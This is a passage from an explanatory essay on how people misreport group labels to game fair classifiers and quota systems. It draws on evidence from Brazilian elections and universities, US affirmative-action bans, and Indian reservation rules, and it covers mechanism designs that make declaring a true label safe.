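| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Ordinary classifier | Fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census: high income | men / women | 63% / 45% | 42% / 39% |
| Communities: low crime | white / non-white | 84% / 26% | 62% / 23% |
| Law students: passing the bar exam | white / non-white | 64% / 35% | 62% / 51% |

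In the first two datasets, the fair classifier narrowed the gap mostly by rejecting people from the better-off group. In such cases, gaming can more easily make it less fair than the ordinary classifier. With the law students, it accepted many more non-white candidates and remained fairer than the ordinary classifier across a wide range of gaming. A designer can make this comparison before launching a rule, using only the two sets of acceptance rates.

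Reversal was common but not universal. It was most likely when designers gave fairness a moderate weight against accuracy, which is probably what most of them would choose. In *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, an earlier version of the work, Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) found reversal only rarely in data on reoffending once the classifiers used several features. The theory also doesn't show that people would do as much gaming as reversal requires.

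In one of their 2023 experiments, Estornell and colleagues tested a fair classifier that used group labels, which people could misreport at a cost, like any other feature. Fairness, measured on the true groups, changed sharply at exactly the budget that first allowed a false label. The reversals were more dramatic than for classifiers that ignored labels.

Gaming is harder for some people than for others, unlike in the lender example. In *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, Keswani and Celis (2022) note earlier findings that people from minority groups often face a greater burden in changing their features, and show that standard fairness constraints don't guarantee a smaller gap in that burden. They propose training classifiers to reduce the gap directly.

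*Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping the criterion secret as a defence does harm, because people who can't tell what a system requires waste effort, and the system rejects more of those who are truly qualified. The paper proposes announcing a list of possible criteria without saying which one is in force. In its simulations, applicants apply repeatedly, for up to 40 rounds, and learn from the decisions. Partial disclosure gave smaller gaps in acceptance rates than full disclosure on three real datasets and one synthetic one. But this protection depends on applicants not knowing the criterion, and the scheme is designed to let them learn it. In the paper's test with the slowest learners, the gap grew by about a tenth between round 5 and round 40.

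Some score changes are welcome, such as when a student raises a test score by studying. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who can fake a better score with little effort or earn one with more, while their group labels stay fixed. A firm that equalises acceptance rates without anticipating how people will respond can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve, because a lower cutoff lets its members qualify with lower scores. In simulations based on US credit score statistics, a firm that anticipated the response equalised acceptance rates without weakening that incentive.

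## How many people switch: the evidence

The damage in the admissions office depends on s, the share of gainers who switch. To measure s, a researcher needs to know who could have gained, which label they would have reported without the rule, and which label they did report. Studies usually have only some of this information, so most published figures measure something close to s and need adjusting before a designer can use them.

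### Candidates who changed race when money followed

The largest counts of switching come from elections in Brazil, where candidates declare a race when they register. Most choose white (*branco*), mixed (*pardo*) or black (*preto*), and the election rules treat mixed and black candidates as one group, Afro-Brazilians. In 2020 the electoral court required parties to share campaign funds and airtime between white and Afro-Brazilian candidates in proportion to their numbers. As Miguel (2026) explains in *A dança das autodeclarações raciais nas eleições*, Afro-Brazilian candidates must now get at least 30% of public campaign money. From 2022 to 2030, votes for them in elections to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, also count double when the state calculates each party's future funding, even if the candidate loses.

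The political scientist Andrew Janusz compared candidates' declarations in 2020 with earlier ones and found that more than 42,000 candidates had changed their declared race since their last campaign (The World, 2021). Of the 28,764 Afro-Brazilians who won seats as mayors or councillors, 4,580 (16%) had declared another race in 2016, nearly all of them white. Afro-Brazilians were 56% of the population and 43% of elected officials, according to The Conversation (2021). If the 4,580 were not counted as Afro-Brazilian, their share of elected officials would be about 36%.

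The 16% is the share of Afro-Brazilian winners who had switched. It does not estimate s, which is the number of switchers divided by the number of people who could have gained from switching. It also leaves out first-time candidates, who have no earlier declaration to compare.

Counts of changed declarations also include many changes that bring no advantage. *25,000+ Candidates Change Declared Race for 2020 Election* (The Rio Times, 2020) reports that the news site G1 found over 25,000 people who ran in both 2016 and 2020 and changed their declared race. Only 10,454 of them, about 40%, changed from white to mixed or black. In the newest count, which Miguel takes from the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, about 13,700 of the candidates in 2026 had run before, and 2,136 of them (15.6%) declared a different race this time.

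| Change in 2026 | Candidates | Effect on eligibility for the money |
|---|---|---|
| White to mixed | 828 | Gained |
| Mixed to white | 596 | Lost |
| Mixed to black | 287 | None |
| Black to mixed | 271 | None |
| All other changes | 154 | Depends on the change |

More than a quarter of these people moved between mixed and black, which the rule treats alike, and almost 600 gave up their eligibility. Some people would switch even if no money were at stake. Candidates told CNN (2021) that they or their staff had filled in the form wrongly, that their family gave them a claim to more than one race, or that they had come to feel they belonged to a different group. According to The Brazilian Report (2022), 43 of the 124 lawmakers elected as mixed or black in 2018, before the funding rule existed, changed their declaration to white on taking office.

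A rough estimate of s has to allow for this background movement. Afro-Brazilians were 49.9% of all candidates in 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Candidatos se declaram negros por vantagem eleitoral, afetando ação afirmativa* (2026). If repeat candidates had been split about evenly between white candidates and others at their previous election, about 6,850 of them had been white, and 12% of those moved to mixed. About 9% of the others moved from mixed to white. If as many candidates would have moved from white to mixed without the money as moved from mixed to white, the money accounts for about 3 percentage points. If no white candidates would have moved to mixed without the money, it accounts for all 12.

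Even 12% could understate the rule's full effect, because anyone who switched in 2020 or 2022 and kept the new label doesn't count as a switcher in 2026. The denominator also matters. In mid-August, Portal AZ's *De 2022 para 2026, 786 candidatos mudam declaração de raça ao TSE* (2026) put the share of candidates who had changed since 2022 at 4.5%, but it divided by all 17,413 registrations received by then, including people who had not run in 2022.

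### Comparing declarations with appearance

To include first-time candidates, researchers have compared racial declarations with how other people classify the candidates. Miguel describes a study by Fernanda Portela Ferreira and Elda Coelho de Azevedo Bussinguer, who showed five evaluators the official photographs of 141 members of Congress elected in 2022 who had declared themselves mixed or black. The evaluators agreed with the declarations of three of the six senators and 26 of the 135 deputies. By the evaluators' judgement, Afro-Brazilians held 5% of the seats in the Chamber, compared with 26% based on the members' declarations. In September 2026, researchers classed as white 1,331 candidates for the Chamber who had declared themselves mixed or black, one in three of those running, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Um em cada três candidatos à Câmara se declara preto ou pardo* (2026).

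These figures are far higher than the counts of changed declarations, partly because they include people who never switched, such as a man who has called himself mixed all his life but whom strangers see as white. Of the 108 deputies whom the evaluators saw as white, 102 had declared themselves mixed and six black. The five evaluators all identified as black and saw only photographs, although Ferreira and Bussinguer would have preferred a more varied panel and meetings in person. A different panel might have accepted more of the 102 as mixed. Whether those deputies over-claimed depends on whether the rule is meant for people with Afro-Brazilian ancestors or for people whom others treat as Afro-Brazilian, which a designer has to decide before counting false labels.

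### Quotas at the University of Brasília

In 2004 the University of Brasília, which was selective and charged no tuition, began reserving 20% of the places in each department for applicants who identified as black. In practice, this group included many people of mixed race. Andrew Francis and Maria Tannuri-Pianto compared two rounds of admissions before the change with three after it. Emory University's *Analysis finds benefits to racial quotas in Brazilian higher education* (2012) reports that they interviewed more than 2,000 students and photographed more than 700. A Brazilian panel then rated the skin tones in the photographs from one (lightest) to seven (darkest). For many students, the researchers therefore had the race they declared to the university, the race they gave in an interview where nothing was at stake, and the panel's rating of their skin tone.

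Some students told the university that they were black but told the interviewers that they were not. Students with intermediate skin tones were the most likely to do this. The darkest-skinned students, by contrast, were more likely after the quotas began to call themselves black both on the application and in the interview. Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2012), in *Using Brazil's Racial Continuum to Examine the Short-Term Effects of Affirmative Action*, conclude that the quotas led some people to misrepresent their race and inspired others to consider themselves black.

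Their next article, *Endogenous Race in Brazil* (Francis and Tannuri-Pianto, 2013), divides students into five equal groups by skin tone. After the quotas, students in the two darkest groups were less likely to call themselves white. Those in the second-darkest group were more likely to say mixed, and those in the darkest were more likely to say black. Some of the new declarations therefore came from people the quota was for. *Inside the black box* (2015) reports on a second survey, taken after the students had left university, in which more of them still identified as black than before the quotas.

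The Brasília research shows which people responded and how, but it can't give a value for s. Its interviews covered only students, so they missed applicants who misreported their race and were rejected, and white applicants who could have gained by lying but didn't. The university also interviewed applicants for reserved places to check their race, which probably discouraged some false claims. They could be more common at an institution without checks.

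### Separating lies, new identities and new applicants

When more people declare a favoured label, some may be lying, some may have come to see themselves differently, and some may be members of the group who wouldn't have applied before. Researchers separate out these new applicants by holding appearance constant. At Brasília, the share of students with the darkest skin rose from 5.6% to 9%, so more students would have declared themselves black even if nobody had described themselves differently.

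Suppose the admissions office starts reserving seats for group B, and outside raters judge from photographs which group each of its 1,000 applicants belongs to.

| | Year before the reserve | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom raters place in B | 200 | 250 |
| Share of these who declare B | 80% | 88% |
| Applicants whom raters place in A | 800 | 750 |
| Share of these who declare B | 4% | 8% |
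| Total who declare B | 192 | 280 |

Declarations of B rose by 88. If the shares had stayed at 80% and 4%, the new set of applicants would have produced 230 declarations, so 38 of the 88 come from a change in who applied. The other 50 come from people describing themselves differently, of whom the raters place 20 in B and 30 in A.

To separate lies from new identities, the office can survey the same applicants anonymously. If 280 applicants claim to belong to B on the application form but only 255 do in the survey, about 25 of the 50 additional claims are lies, and the other 25 come from people who have changed how they see themselves. If 150 members of A could have gained by lying, s, the share of them who lied, is 25/150, or about 17%.

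Each step can introduce errors. Raters may be wrong, since observers disagree even when no quota is involved. For example, *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues, 2023) describes research on Brazilian workers whose race changed in official records because a new employer classified them differently. An applicant who lied on the form may repeat the lie in the survey, so the survey tends to undercount lies. It can also overcount them, because some people of mixed ancestry sincerely describe themselves one way on a college application and another way in private.

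Comparing two years also can't separate the effect of a rule from a wider change in society. For example, Brazilians of every skin tone chose darker labels in 2023 than in 2010. Comparing the office with a similar one that has no reserve would help, unless the reserve also influences people's views elsewhere.

### When American states removed the incentive

Francisca Antman and Brian Duncan studied the opposite change, in which a label stops being useful. From the late 1990s, several US states banned racial preferences in public hiring, contracting and university admissions. In *Incentives to Identify* (Antman and Duncan, 2014), they reasoned that the bans would give people with some black ancestry less reason to identify as black. They also expected people with some Asian ancestry to have more reason to identify as Asian, because selective universities had tended to put applicants with that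 label at a disadvantage.

"Incentives to Identify" used the 1990 census and later national surveys, which ask about race and ancestry separately, to study how bans on affirmative action affected the race people reported. It compared how often people with the same reported ancestry chose a given race before and after a ban, using states without a ban as a comparison. The version published in 2015 reported that bans made people of part-black ancestry about 30% less likely to identify as black, and people of part-Asian ancestry about 20% more likely to identify as Asian.

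The 30% figure, which people may still come across, was wrong. In a correction with the same main title, Antman and Duncan (2019) explain that a coding error had put 0.55% of the sample of 36 million people in the wrong ancestry group. As a result, half of the people in the part-black group didn't belong there, and most of those had Asian ancestry. In the corrected analysis, which runs to 2017, people of part-black ancestry were 2.2% to 4.4% more likely to identify as black after a ban, the opposite of what one would expect from the incentive. People of part-Asian ancestry were still more likely to identify as Asian, by 12.3% to 21.4%. The 21.4% figure is for people who listed an Asian ancestry second, and is a rise of about 13 percentage points from a base of 62%.

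The Asian result is the best evidence here that people hide a label when it counts against them and reclaim it when it no longer does. But the two groups moved in the same direction despite having opposite incentives, so incentives alone can't explain the results. Antman and Duncan suggest that the campaigns over the bans may have made people think more about race, or that affirmative action had attached a stigma to claiming a minority label. Either could explain part of the Asian change too. Part-black people also had little room to change, since 91% already identified as black.

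Another limit for a designer is that census figures measure how people see themselves when nothing depends on their answer. An applicant of part-Asian ancestry might tick "Asian" on the census but leave the question blank on a college application.

### Why most people who could gain don't switch

In 2026, 84% of Brazil's repeat candidates declared the same race as before, and by the rough estimate nearly nine in ten white ones did. Applicants at Brasília also passed up an advantage. IMDS, a Brazilian research institute, reports in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education* (2023) that about a third of the applicants who lost places because of the quotas were mixed or black. Their scores would have got them in if there had been no quotas, so most would probably have won a reserved place if they had claimed one.

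One reason people don't switch is that the new label can bring disadvantages outside the allocation rule. In Antman and Duncan's model, people weigh the benefits of a minority identity against harms such as discrimination, within limits set by their appearance and ancestry. In Brazil, many people who could call themselves black would rather not. When a survey described in *Unmixing for Race Making in Brazil* made mixed-race people choose between black and white, almost half chose white. People may also value their identity for its own sake and dislike denying it, even to get a university place.

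Public exposure also discourages switching. ACM Neto, a candidate for governor of Bahia, had declared himself mixed, but after a public controversy he registered as white for 2026, according to Terra's *ACM Neto muda autodeclaração racial de pardo para branco em 2026* (2026). The deputy Elmar Nascimento had gone from white to mixed after the campaign quota began. When his 2026 registration listed him as black, he blamed a typing error, as Macia (2026) reports in *Deputado se diz "preto" em registro de candidatura*. An admissions office that keeps declarations private lacks this deterrent, so its applicants may switch more often than politicians do.

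In other respects, candidates may be more willing to switch than students, because they have advisers who know the rules and their party shares the benefit and often handles the paperwork. Miguel cites research by Lucas de Santana Módolo that found 450 candidates for federal deputy in 2022 who were registered as mixed or black after being registered as white in 2018 or 2020. Only 23 of them won, but all 450 helped their parties qualify for money and airtime. An organisation that benefits from a label may also choose it itself. In the Mexican state of Oaxaca in 2018, parties that had to nominate as many women as men registered some men as transgender women.

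### What predicts switching

Of the conditions that make switching more likely, a blurred boundary between groups has the most evidence. Students of intermediate skin tone were the most likely to give the university one label and the interviewers another. Of the 307 candidates in Módolo's study who switched from the white label they had in 2020, 273 moved to mixed and only 34 to black, although both labels bring the same money. In the United States, the changes after a ban were largest among people whose link to the minority group was probably more distant. A person with one grandparent from the favoured group can claim the label without feeling dishonest, and a checker will find it hard to prove them wrong.

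Weak checks should also matter, but none of these studies varied the checks while holding everything else constant. In Brazil, university applicants for reserved places face verification commissions, while political candidates have mostly faced none. But this year electoral courts have begun to ask some candidates to explain a changed declaration of color, as they did with three in the state of Paraíba, according to PB Agora's *Três candidatos da PB mudam autodeclaração de cor* (2026). The two settings also differ in the prize and in who applies, so comparing their switching rates won't isolate the effect of checking.

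The evidence on how the size of the benefit affects switching is indirect. After Brazil's federal universities began to reserve places for pupils from public schools, transfers from private schools rose most among non-white pupils, who had the most to gain. In colonial Punjab, people changed their recorded caste in response to a land law that treated castes differently, according to work by Guilhem Cassan that Antman and Duncan cite. But publicity about a rule may change some answers even when people gain nothing by switching. In the *Unmixing* survey, mentioning quotas for black people nearly doubled the share of respondents who chose that category.

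When cutoffs are visible, applicants can more easily see what they would gain by switching labels. Zeidan and colleagues explain that Brazil's central admissions platform lets applicants compare their marks with each course's cutoffs before they choose, whereas they once had to choose months before the exam. Someone two points below the general cutoff and ten above the reserved one can see that the reserved label would put them above the cutoff. More switching seems likely under such a system, though none of these studies has measured how much.

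### Choosing a number for the office

Because blurred boundaries matter so much, the office should estimate s in two parts. The first is b, the share of would-be gainers who could plausibly claim label B, for instance because they have a relative in the group. The second is r, the share of those people who do claim it. Then s is about b × r, plus the share of would-be gainers who have no plausible claim but would invent a connection.

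The Brazilian election figures suggest that r is 3% to 12% in a single round when the boundary between groups is blurred and there are few checks. If a fifth of the 144 gainers in group A could plausibly claim B and r is 12%, then s is 2.4%, and by the formula for the new cutoff, true members of B keep about 17 of their 20 places. If half of those who could plausibly claim B do so, s is 10% and true members keep nine places. If everyone in A could plausibly claim B, as when the label is an opinion on a form, r equals s, and at 12% true members would keep about eight places.

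These values are not forecasts, because the 3% to 12% range comes from politicians, not applicants, and rests on a guess about how many of those politicians had previously been labeled white. The office can use the values to see how much the rate of switching matters, then replace them after the first year with its own figure from an anonymous survey. It should repeat the survey in later years, because applicants learn from earlier applicants which label got people in.

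## Reserved places where claiming a true label never hurts

If the label for group B required a certificate that outsiders couldn't obtain, nobody in group A could claim it, and the share of people who switch among those who would gain by it would be zero. Members of B could still choose not to show the certificate. In the case above where the schools improve, five members of B with scores between 90 and 92 get in only if they don't mention their group.

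People can hide many labels but not fake them, because authorities usually require proof of family income, schooling or a disability. For such labels, a designer can aim for a rule under which claiming a true label never lowers the claimant's chances. The office's rule falls short of this because it reserves the other 80 places for people who don't declare B. Brazil's education ministry made the same mistake with several labels.

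### Brazil's five sets of seats

In August 2012 the Brazilian congress reserved half of the places in every federal university programme for students from public schools. Half of those places were for students from low-income families. A share was also reserved for black, mixed-race and indigenous students, in proportion to their numbers in the state. Aygün and Bó (2020), in *College Admission with Multidimensional Privileges*, call these students minorities, although they are the majority in Brazil as a whole.

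The ministry suggested splitting each programme's seats into five separate sets. If a programme has q seats and minorities are a share r of the state's population, the sets have the sizes below, with fractions rounded up. The cutoffs in the last column are invented.

| Seats for students who declare | Size | With 80 seats and r = 25% | Invented cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public school, low income, minority | qr/4 | 5 | 680 |
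| Public school, low income | q(1 − r)/4 | 15 | 660 |
| Public school, minority | qr/4 | 5 | 690 |
| Public school only | q(1 − r)/4 | 15 | 670 |
| Nothing (open seats) | the rest | 40 | 700 |

Each student competed for one set of places, which went to those with the highest marks in a national exam. Suppose a low-income minority student from a public school scores 675. If she declares all three characteristics, she misses the cutoff of 680. If she doesn't declare her race, the cutoff is 660 and she gets in. She would also get in if she declared only her public school. A low-income student from outside the minority gets in with 661, despite a lower mark and one fewer disadvantage.

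Real cutoffs in 2013 had the same pattern. For history at the Federal University of São Paulo, low-income minority students needed a score of 684.29, while other low-income students from public schools needed 667.92. In economics, those other low-income students needed 732.68, more than the 719.26 needed for an open seat. Their reserve had 111 applicants per seat, compared with about 42 per open seat. A reserve can therefore be harder to enter than the open competition because many good students want the same few places.

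Aygün and Bó compared the cutoffs for different sets of seats in all 3,187 programmes that used the guidelines on Brazil's central admissions platform in 2013. Where a set of seats had a higher cutoff than a set requiring fewer labels, a student with a mark between the two could gain by hiding a label. This happened at least once in more than 49% of programmes, according to their abstract and the American Economic Association's *Affirmative action's unintended consequences* (2021). The table in their accepted manuscript lists 1,730 such programmes, or 54%. Most often, in 935 programmes, the cutoff was higher for low-income minority students than for minority students who did not declare low income. In 384 programmes, the public-school seats had a higher cutoff than the open ones.

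The average gap was between 9 and 15 points, depending on the comparison. A gap that size could affect many admissions, since about 61% of cutoffs lay between 600 and 700. But Aygün and Bó had no marks for rejected students, so they couldn't show that any student's mark fell in a gap. They argue that this probably happened, because there were almost 14 candidates for every seat.

Aygün and Bó studied 2013, when universities could reserve as little as an eighth of their seats, and they expected the problem to shrink, but not disappear, as the reserves grew. Senado Federal's *PL 2017/2023* (2023), a bill to change the system, cites a 2022 newspaper report that quota students faced a higher cutoff than other students in 25% of courses.

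The five sets would have worked if students with more disadvantages always had lower marks. Aygün and Bó prove that a slightly weaker condition is enough. The condition is that, for each combination of labels, the best student who misses its seats has a lower mark than everyone who claims only some of those labels. No student can then gain by hiding a label, provided that every set has enough applicants to fill it.

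### A rule under which claiming is always safe

Aygün and Bó call their condition privilege monotonicity. Let C(Y) be the students whom a programme chooses from a set of applications Y, and let (s, T) be an application from student s declaring the labels T. The condition is that, whatever the other applications Y are,

if s is not chosen from Y ∪ {(s, T)}, then s is not chosen from Y ∪ {(s, T′)}, for every T′ ⊆ T.

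If a student misses out when she declares all her labels, she would also have missed out by declaring only some of them. A further fairness condition requires that when a student misses out, everyone who gets in with a lower mark has declared at least one label that she did not.

Their rule meets both conditions. It works seat by seat:

1. Put the programme's seats in some order.
2. For a seat reserved for certain labels, consider every remaining applicant who declares at least those labels. Extra labels don't matter. Give the seat to the one with the best mark.
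3. If no such applicant remains, offer the seat to the other applicants, starting with the combination of labels that comes highest in a fixed order. Students who declare nothing come last.
4. For an open seat, consider everyone who remains, again by mark.

Their example shows the difference. A programme has eight seats in a state where minorities are half of the population, so each reserved set has one seat and four seats are open. Nine students apply, listed here from best mark to worst.

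| Student | Labels | Five separate sets | Aygün and Bó's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | None | In | In |
| 5 | Public school, low income, minority | In | In |
| 6 | Public school, low income, minority | Out | In |
| 7 | Public school, low income | In | In |
| 8 | Public school, minority | In | In |
| 9 | Public school | In | Out |

With separate sets, student 6 loses the only low-income minority seat to student 5, while three students with lower marks get in. Under the new rule, she also competes for the minority seat and beats student 8 for it. Student 8 then takes the public-school seat from student 9, who has the lowest mark of all.

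Hiding a label can't help a student under this rule because declaring fewer labels never raises her rank for any seat. Suppose she declares all her labels and gets no seat. Then every seat went to someone who ranked above her for it. If she drops a label, she ranks the same or lower for each seat, so the same people get the seats.

The designer can fill the seats in any order without breaking this guarantee, but the order affects who gets in. Suppose there are two seats, one reserved and one open, and the students with the best and third-best marks hold the label. If the programme fills the reserved seat first, the best student takes it and the second-best takes the open seat. If it fills the open seat first, the best student takes that one and the third-best takes the reserved seat, so label holders get both seats instead of one.

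### From one programme to a whole country

When students apply to many programmes at once, they can misreport their preferences as well as their labels. A student might leave a popular programme off her list because she fears wasting a choice. Aygün and Bó combine their rule with a version of deferred acceptance, a procedure that economists use to match students to schools:

1. Each student submits a ranked list of programmes and her labels.
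2. A student without a place applies to the best programme on her list that has not yet turned her down.
3. The programme applies the seat rule to everyone who has applied so far. It holds the winners provisionally and turns down the rest.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every student has a provisional place or has reached the end of her list. The places then become final.

They prove that this mechanism is strategy-proof (the usual term in matching theory for incentive compatible), so no student can do better than to report her true ranking and all her labels. A student loses nothing by applying to her favourite first, because programmes hold places only provisionally and a later applicant with a stronger claim can still displace an earlier one. She loses nothing by declaring a label because of the seat rule. The result is also stable, meaning that no student ends up with a programme she likes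 less than one that would choose her under its own rule.

The proof assumes that students can list as many programmes as they like. The Brazilian platform let them list only two, so a student still had to guess which two were worth listing. The proof also assumes that students care only about which programme they get, not which kind of seat.

Students must also be unable to claim labels they don't hold. That was true of income and schooling in Brazil, but students could claim minority status simply by declaring it, a possibility that Aygün and Bó set aside. With separate sets of seats, a false minority claim could hurt a student's chances if the minority seats had the higher cutoff. Under a rule that meets their condition, an extra label never hurts, so a student risks nothing by lying unless someone checks.

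### What Brazil changed in 2023

Brazil's Congress revised the quota law in 2023. Before that, quota students competed only for quota places, even if their marks were good enough for an open one, according to the government leaflet *A Lei de Cotas foi atualizada* (gov.br). Under the new law, *Lei 14.723-2023* (Planalto, 2023), candidates for federal technical schools compete for open places first, and for reserved places only if their marks are too low for an open one.

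The education ministry set the same order for universities in Ministério da Educação's *Portaria Nº 2.027, de 16 de novembro de 2023* (2023). Universities first rank all applicants together and fill the open seats. They then consider the remaining quota applicants for eight reserved sets, in this order:

- public school, any income: everyone, then people with disabilities, then *quilombolas* (members of communities that descend from people who resisted slavery), then black, mixed-race and indigenous students;
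- public school, low income: the same four groups in the same order.

A low-income black student from a public school qualifies for four of these sets. Counting the open seats, she has five chances in turn, and declaring less would only remove some of them. The 2023 procedure is therefore close to Aygün and Bó's rule, with the seats ordered from the least to the most demanding. In their eight-seat example, it admits students 1 to 8, as their rule does. The low-income minority seat is still empty after the other sets are full, because students 5 and 6 already have places. The ministry offers unfilled seats first to applicants who are black, mixed-race, indigenous, *quilombola* or disabled, so student 8 takes it.

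Some of the new sets are tiny. Where *quilombolas* are 1% of the population, their share of a programme's 20 low-income seats is 0.2 of a seat, which the ministry rounds up to one. If that one seat were a closed set, its cutoff would be erratic because it would depend on a single rival's mark. Because the sets now overlap, a student who misses that seat can still compete for the others.

Ministério da Educação's *Portaria Nº 1.127, de 22 de novembro de 2024* (2024) keeps this order and clarifies that students who want to compete for reserved seats must ask to do so when they register. Students may still choose not to ask, but this no longer gives them any advantage in admission.

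The 2023 law may have weakened the theory's assumption that students don't care which kind of seat they receive, because it also gives quota students priority for student aid. If students who win open seats lose that priority, a poor student with an excellent mark might prefer a reserved seat, although hiding a label wouldn't get her one.

### India: open places for everyone

India's basic rule has been safe in this sense since 1992. The government reserves 15% of government jobs and public college places for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for Other Backward Classes, a broad category of disadvantaged castes. Since 2019 it has also reserved 10% for poorer people outside those groups. The other 40.5% is open to all. These figures come from Aygün and Turhan's *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations* (2019, revised November 2026). Institutions fill the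 open positions first, by score, and then fill each reserve with its best remaining members. Declaring a caste therefore lets people compete twice instead of once.

Problems arose when officials had to combine these reserves with minimum guarantees for women or people with disabilities. Under the 1995 procedure, a woman could lose a job by declaring her caste, as the three-position example showed. Sönmez and Yenmez found 2,067 cases on such guarantees in India's Supreme Court and state high courts.

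Their remedy is to let everyone compete for the open positions, including the guaranteed ones:

1. From all applicants, choose the best-scoring women until the guarantee for women in the open positions is met. Fill the remaining open positions by score.
2. For each protected caste, fill its positions in the same way from members who still have none.

In the example, the woman from the disadvantaged caste now wins the open position for women, because she scored higher than the woman from the general category. The best-scoring man takes the other open position, and the man from the disadvantaged caste takes the caste position. Anyone from the general category who wins under the new procedure would also have won under the old one.

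Sönmez and Yenmez's incentive compatibility is Aygün and Bó's condition applied to India, and the two-step procedure meets it. When the Supreme Court annulled the 1995 procedure in December 2020, it relied on a different principle, that a lower-scoring applicant may take a position from a higher-scoring eligible one only if this helps to meet a guarantee. The judges endorsed the two-step procedure without requiring it. But Sönmez and Yenmez prove that if nobody has more than one trait that carries a guarantee, the two-step procedure is the only one that satisfies this principle and the Court's other requirements. In pursuing fairness between candidates, the Court therefore also removed the reward for not claiming a trait.

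Indian law leaves open how to count people with several traits. A disabled woman could count towards the guarantees for both women and disabled people, or towards only one of them. Aygün and Turhan show that counting her towards both selects a higher-scoring group, because it frees a position for the next-best candidate. Counting her once gives more positions to people with a protected trait. The state of Odisha requires that she count towards every guarantee she qualifies for, and elsewhere the authority in charge decides.

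Aygün and Turhan also allow for applicants who care which kind of seat they get. Some applicants from protected castes prefer an open seat because they fear stigma, and others prefer a reserved one because scholarships come with it. If a mechanism ignores this, an applicant who wants to avoid a reserved seat has a reason to hide her caste. Aygün and Turhan let applicants rank pairs, such as "college X, open seat" above "college X, reserved seat", and prove that a version of deferred acceptance is then strategy-proof. Their proof requires the groups with guaranteed seats to be nested, as when one reserve is for women and another is for poor widows. If the groups overlap in other ways and each person counts towards every group she belongs to, a stable matching may not exist.

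### What happens to seats that nobody fills

A rule that is safe when every reserve is full can become unsafe when seats are left over. In 2008 India's Supreme Court upheld the 27% reserve for Other Backward Classes in central colleges, and one of the judges wrote that unfilled seats should "revert to the general category". *How to De-reserve Reserves* (Aygün and Turhan, 2021) shows what happens if a college takes this phrase literally and offers those seats only to people from the general category. In the paper's example, a college has six seats, of which three are open, one is reserved for Scheduled Castes and two are reserved for Other Backward Classes.

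| Applicant | Category | Score | Result when everyone declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | General | 99, 98, 97 | Open seats |
| 4 | Other Backward Classes | 96 | Reserved seat |
| 5 | Scheduled Castes | 95 | Reserved seat |
| 6 | Scheduled Castes | 94 | No seat |
| 7 | General | 93 | Left-over seat |

One of the two seats for Other Backward Classes would otherwise stay empty, so it goes to applicant 7. Applicant 6 scored higher but isn't in the general category. If she doesn't declare her caste, the college treats her as a general applicant and she gets the seat. Aygün and Turhan conclude that no rule can follow the literal reading, meet the 1992 requirements and also make it safe to declare one's caste. The 1992 requirements already determine who gets the other five seats, so the rule can't give applicant 6 one of those instead.

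Offering left-over seats to everyone by score solves this, and India's technical universities do so. They match about 1.3 million applicants to 34,000 seats. Since 2015 they have run deferred acceptance for the whole country, turned any empty seats for Other Backward Classes into open seats, and run the whole procedure again until no such seats remain empty. Even this can reward silence. Suppose colleges X and Y each have one open seat and one for Other Backward Classes. Four students apply, from the best score to the worst:

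- students 1 and 2, from the general category, both prefer X;
- students 3 and 4, from Other Backward Classes, both prefer Y.

If everyone is honest, student 2 loses X's open seat to student 1 and moves to Y. There she takes the open seat from student 3, who moves to Y's reserved seat and pushes out student 4. Student 4 then takes the reserved seat at X. No seat is empty, so the procedure stops, although students 2 and 4 would like to swap seats. If student 4 hides her category, X's reserved seat stays empty in the first run. The universities turn it into an open seat, and student 2 gets it in the second run. Y's reserved seat is then empty, and student 4 gets her first choice in the third run.

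Aygün and Turhan have each college convert its own empty seats every time it considers its applicants, instead of waiting for the national matching to finish. X would then have offered student 2 a seat at once, and she would never have displaced anyone at Y. They prove that this version is incentive compatible for both preferences and categories, and that no applicant does worse than under the repeated runs.

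When the college fills the converted seats also matters. In another of their examples, a college has eight seats: three open, one for Scheduled Castes, one for Scheduled Tribes, and three for Other Backward Classes, which have only one applicant. If the college adds the two empty seats to the open ones and starts again, the applicants from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes move into open seats. Their reserved seats become vacant, and Indian rules don't allow anybody else to take them, so only six seats are filled. If the college instead fills the converted seats last, from everyone who remains, two more general applicants get in and all eight seats are filled.

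In *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India*, Aygün and Turhan (2021, revised December 2026) prove that filling converted seats last gives the best set of applicants by score among a family of such rules. The technical universities had chosen to put these seats back at the start to keep the open cutoff above the reserved ones. Filling them last can break that pattern, since the final seats may go to applicants with lower scores than some who hold reserved seats.

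The paper also traces the current law on who may fill these seats. A 2008 order set the cutoff for Other Backward Classes at 10% below the one for open candidates. Jawaharlal Nehru University, in Delhi, took this to mean 10% below the mark of the last person admitted to an open seat, so many reserved seats went to other applicants. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected this reading because applicants couldn't know the standard in advance. Colleges must now announce a minimum mark beforehand, and they give reserved seats to other applicants only when no member of the group who meets it remains.

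Fixing the mark beforehand also avoids a circular problem. Suppose the last open seat goes to someone with 80, so the minimum for Other Backward Classes is 72, and an applicant from that group with 70 misses out. If the college then fills converted seats down to a score of 75 and counts them as open, the minimum falls to 67.5, and the applicant with 70 qualifies for a seat the college has already given away. Aygün and Turhan prove that when converted seats count towards the cutoff, colleges can't meet all the legal requirements at once.

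The wording that caused the problem with applicant 6 is still in use. The 2011 judgment refers to converting the seats into "general category seats". In May 2026 the Delhi High Court confirmed that candidates from the unreserved category may fill them. Aygün and Turhan take "general category" to mean the open category, which includes everyone. A college that took it to mean only people without a reserved category would again reward applicants for hiding their caste.

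### The price in exact targets

To make it safe to claim a true label, the designer must give up control over the exact make-up of those who get in. After the schools improve, the admissions office could drop its rule that the 80 other places are only for people who don't declare B. It could then fill the 20 reserved places either before or after the open ones.

| Rule | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | Places for B | Acceptance rate, A / B | Members of B who gain by silence |
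|---|---|---|---|---|---|
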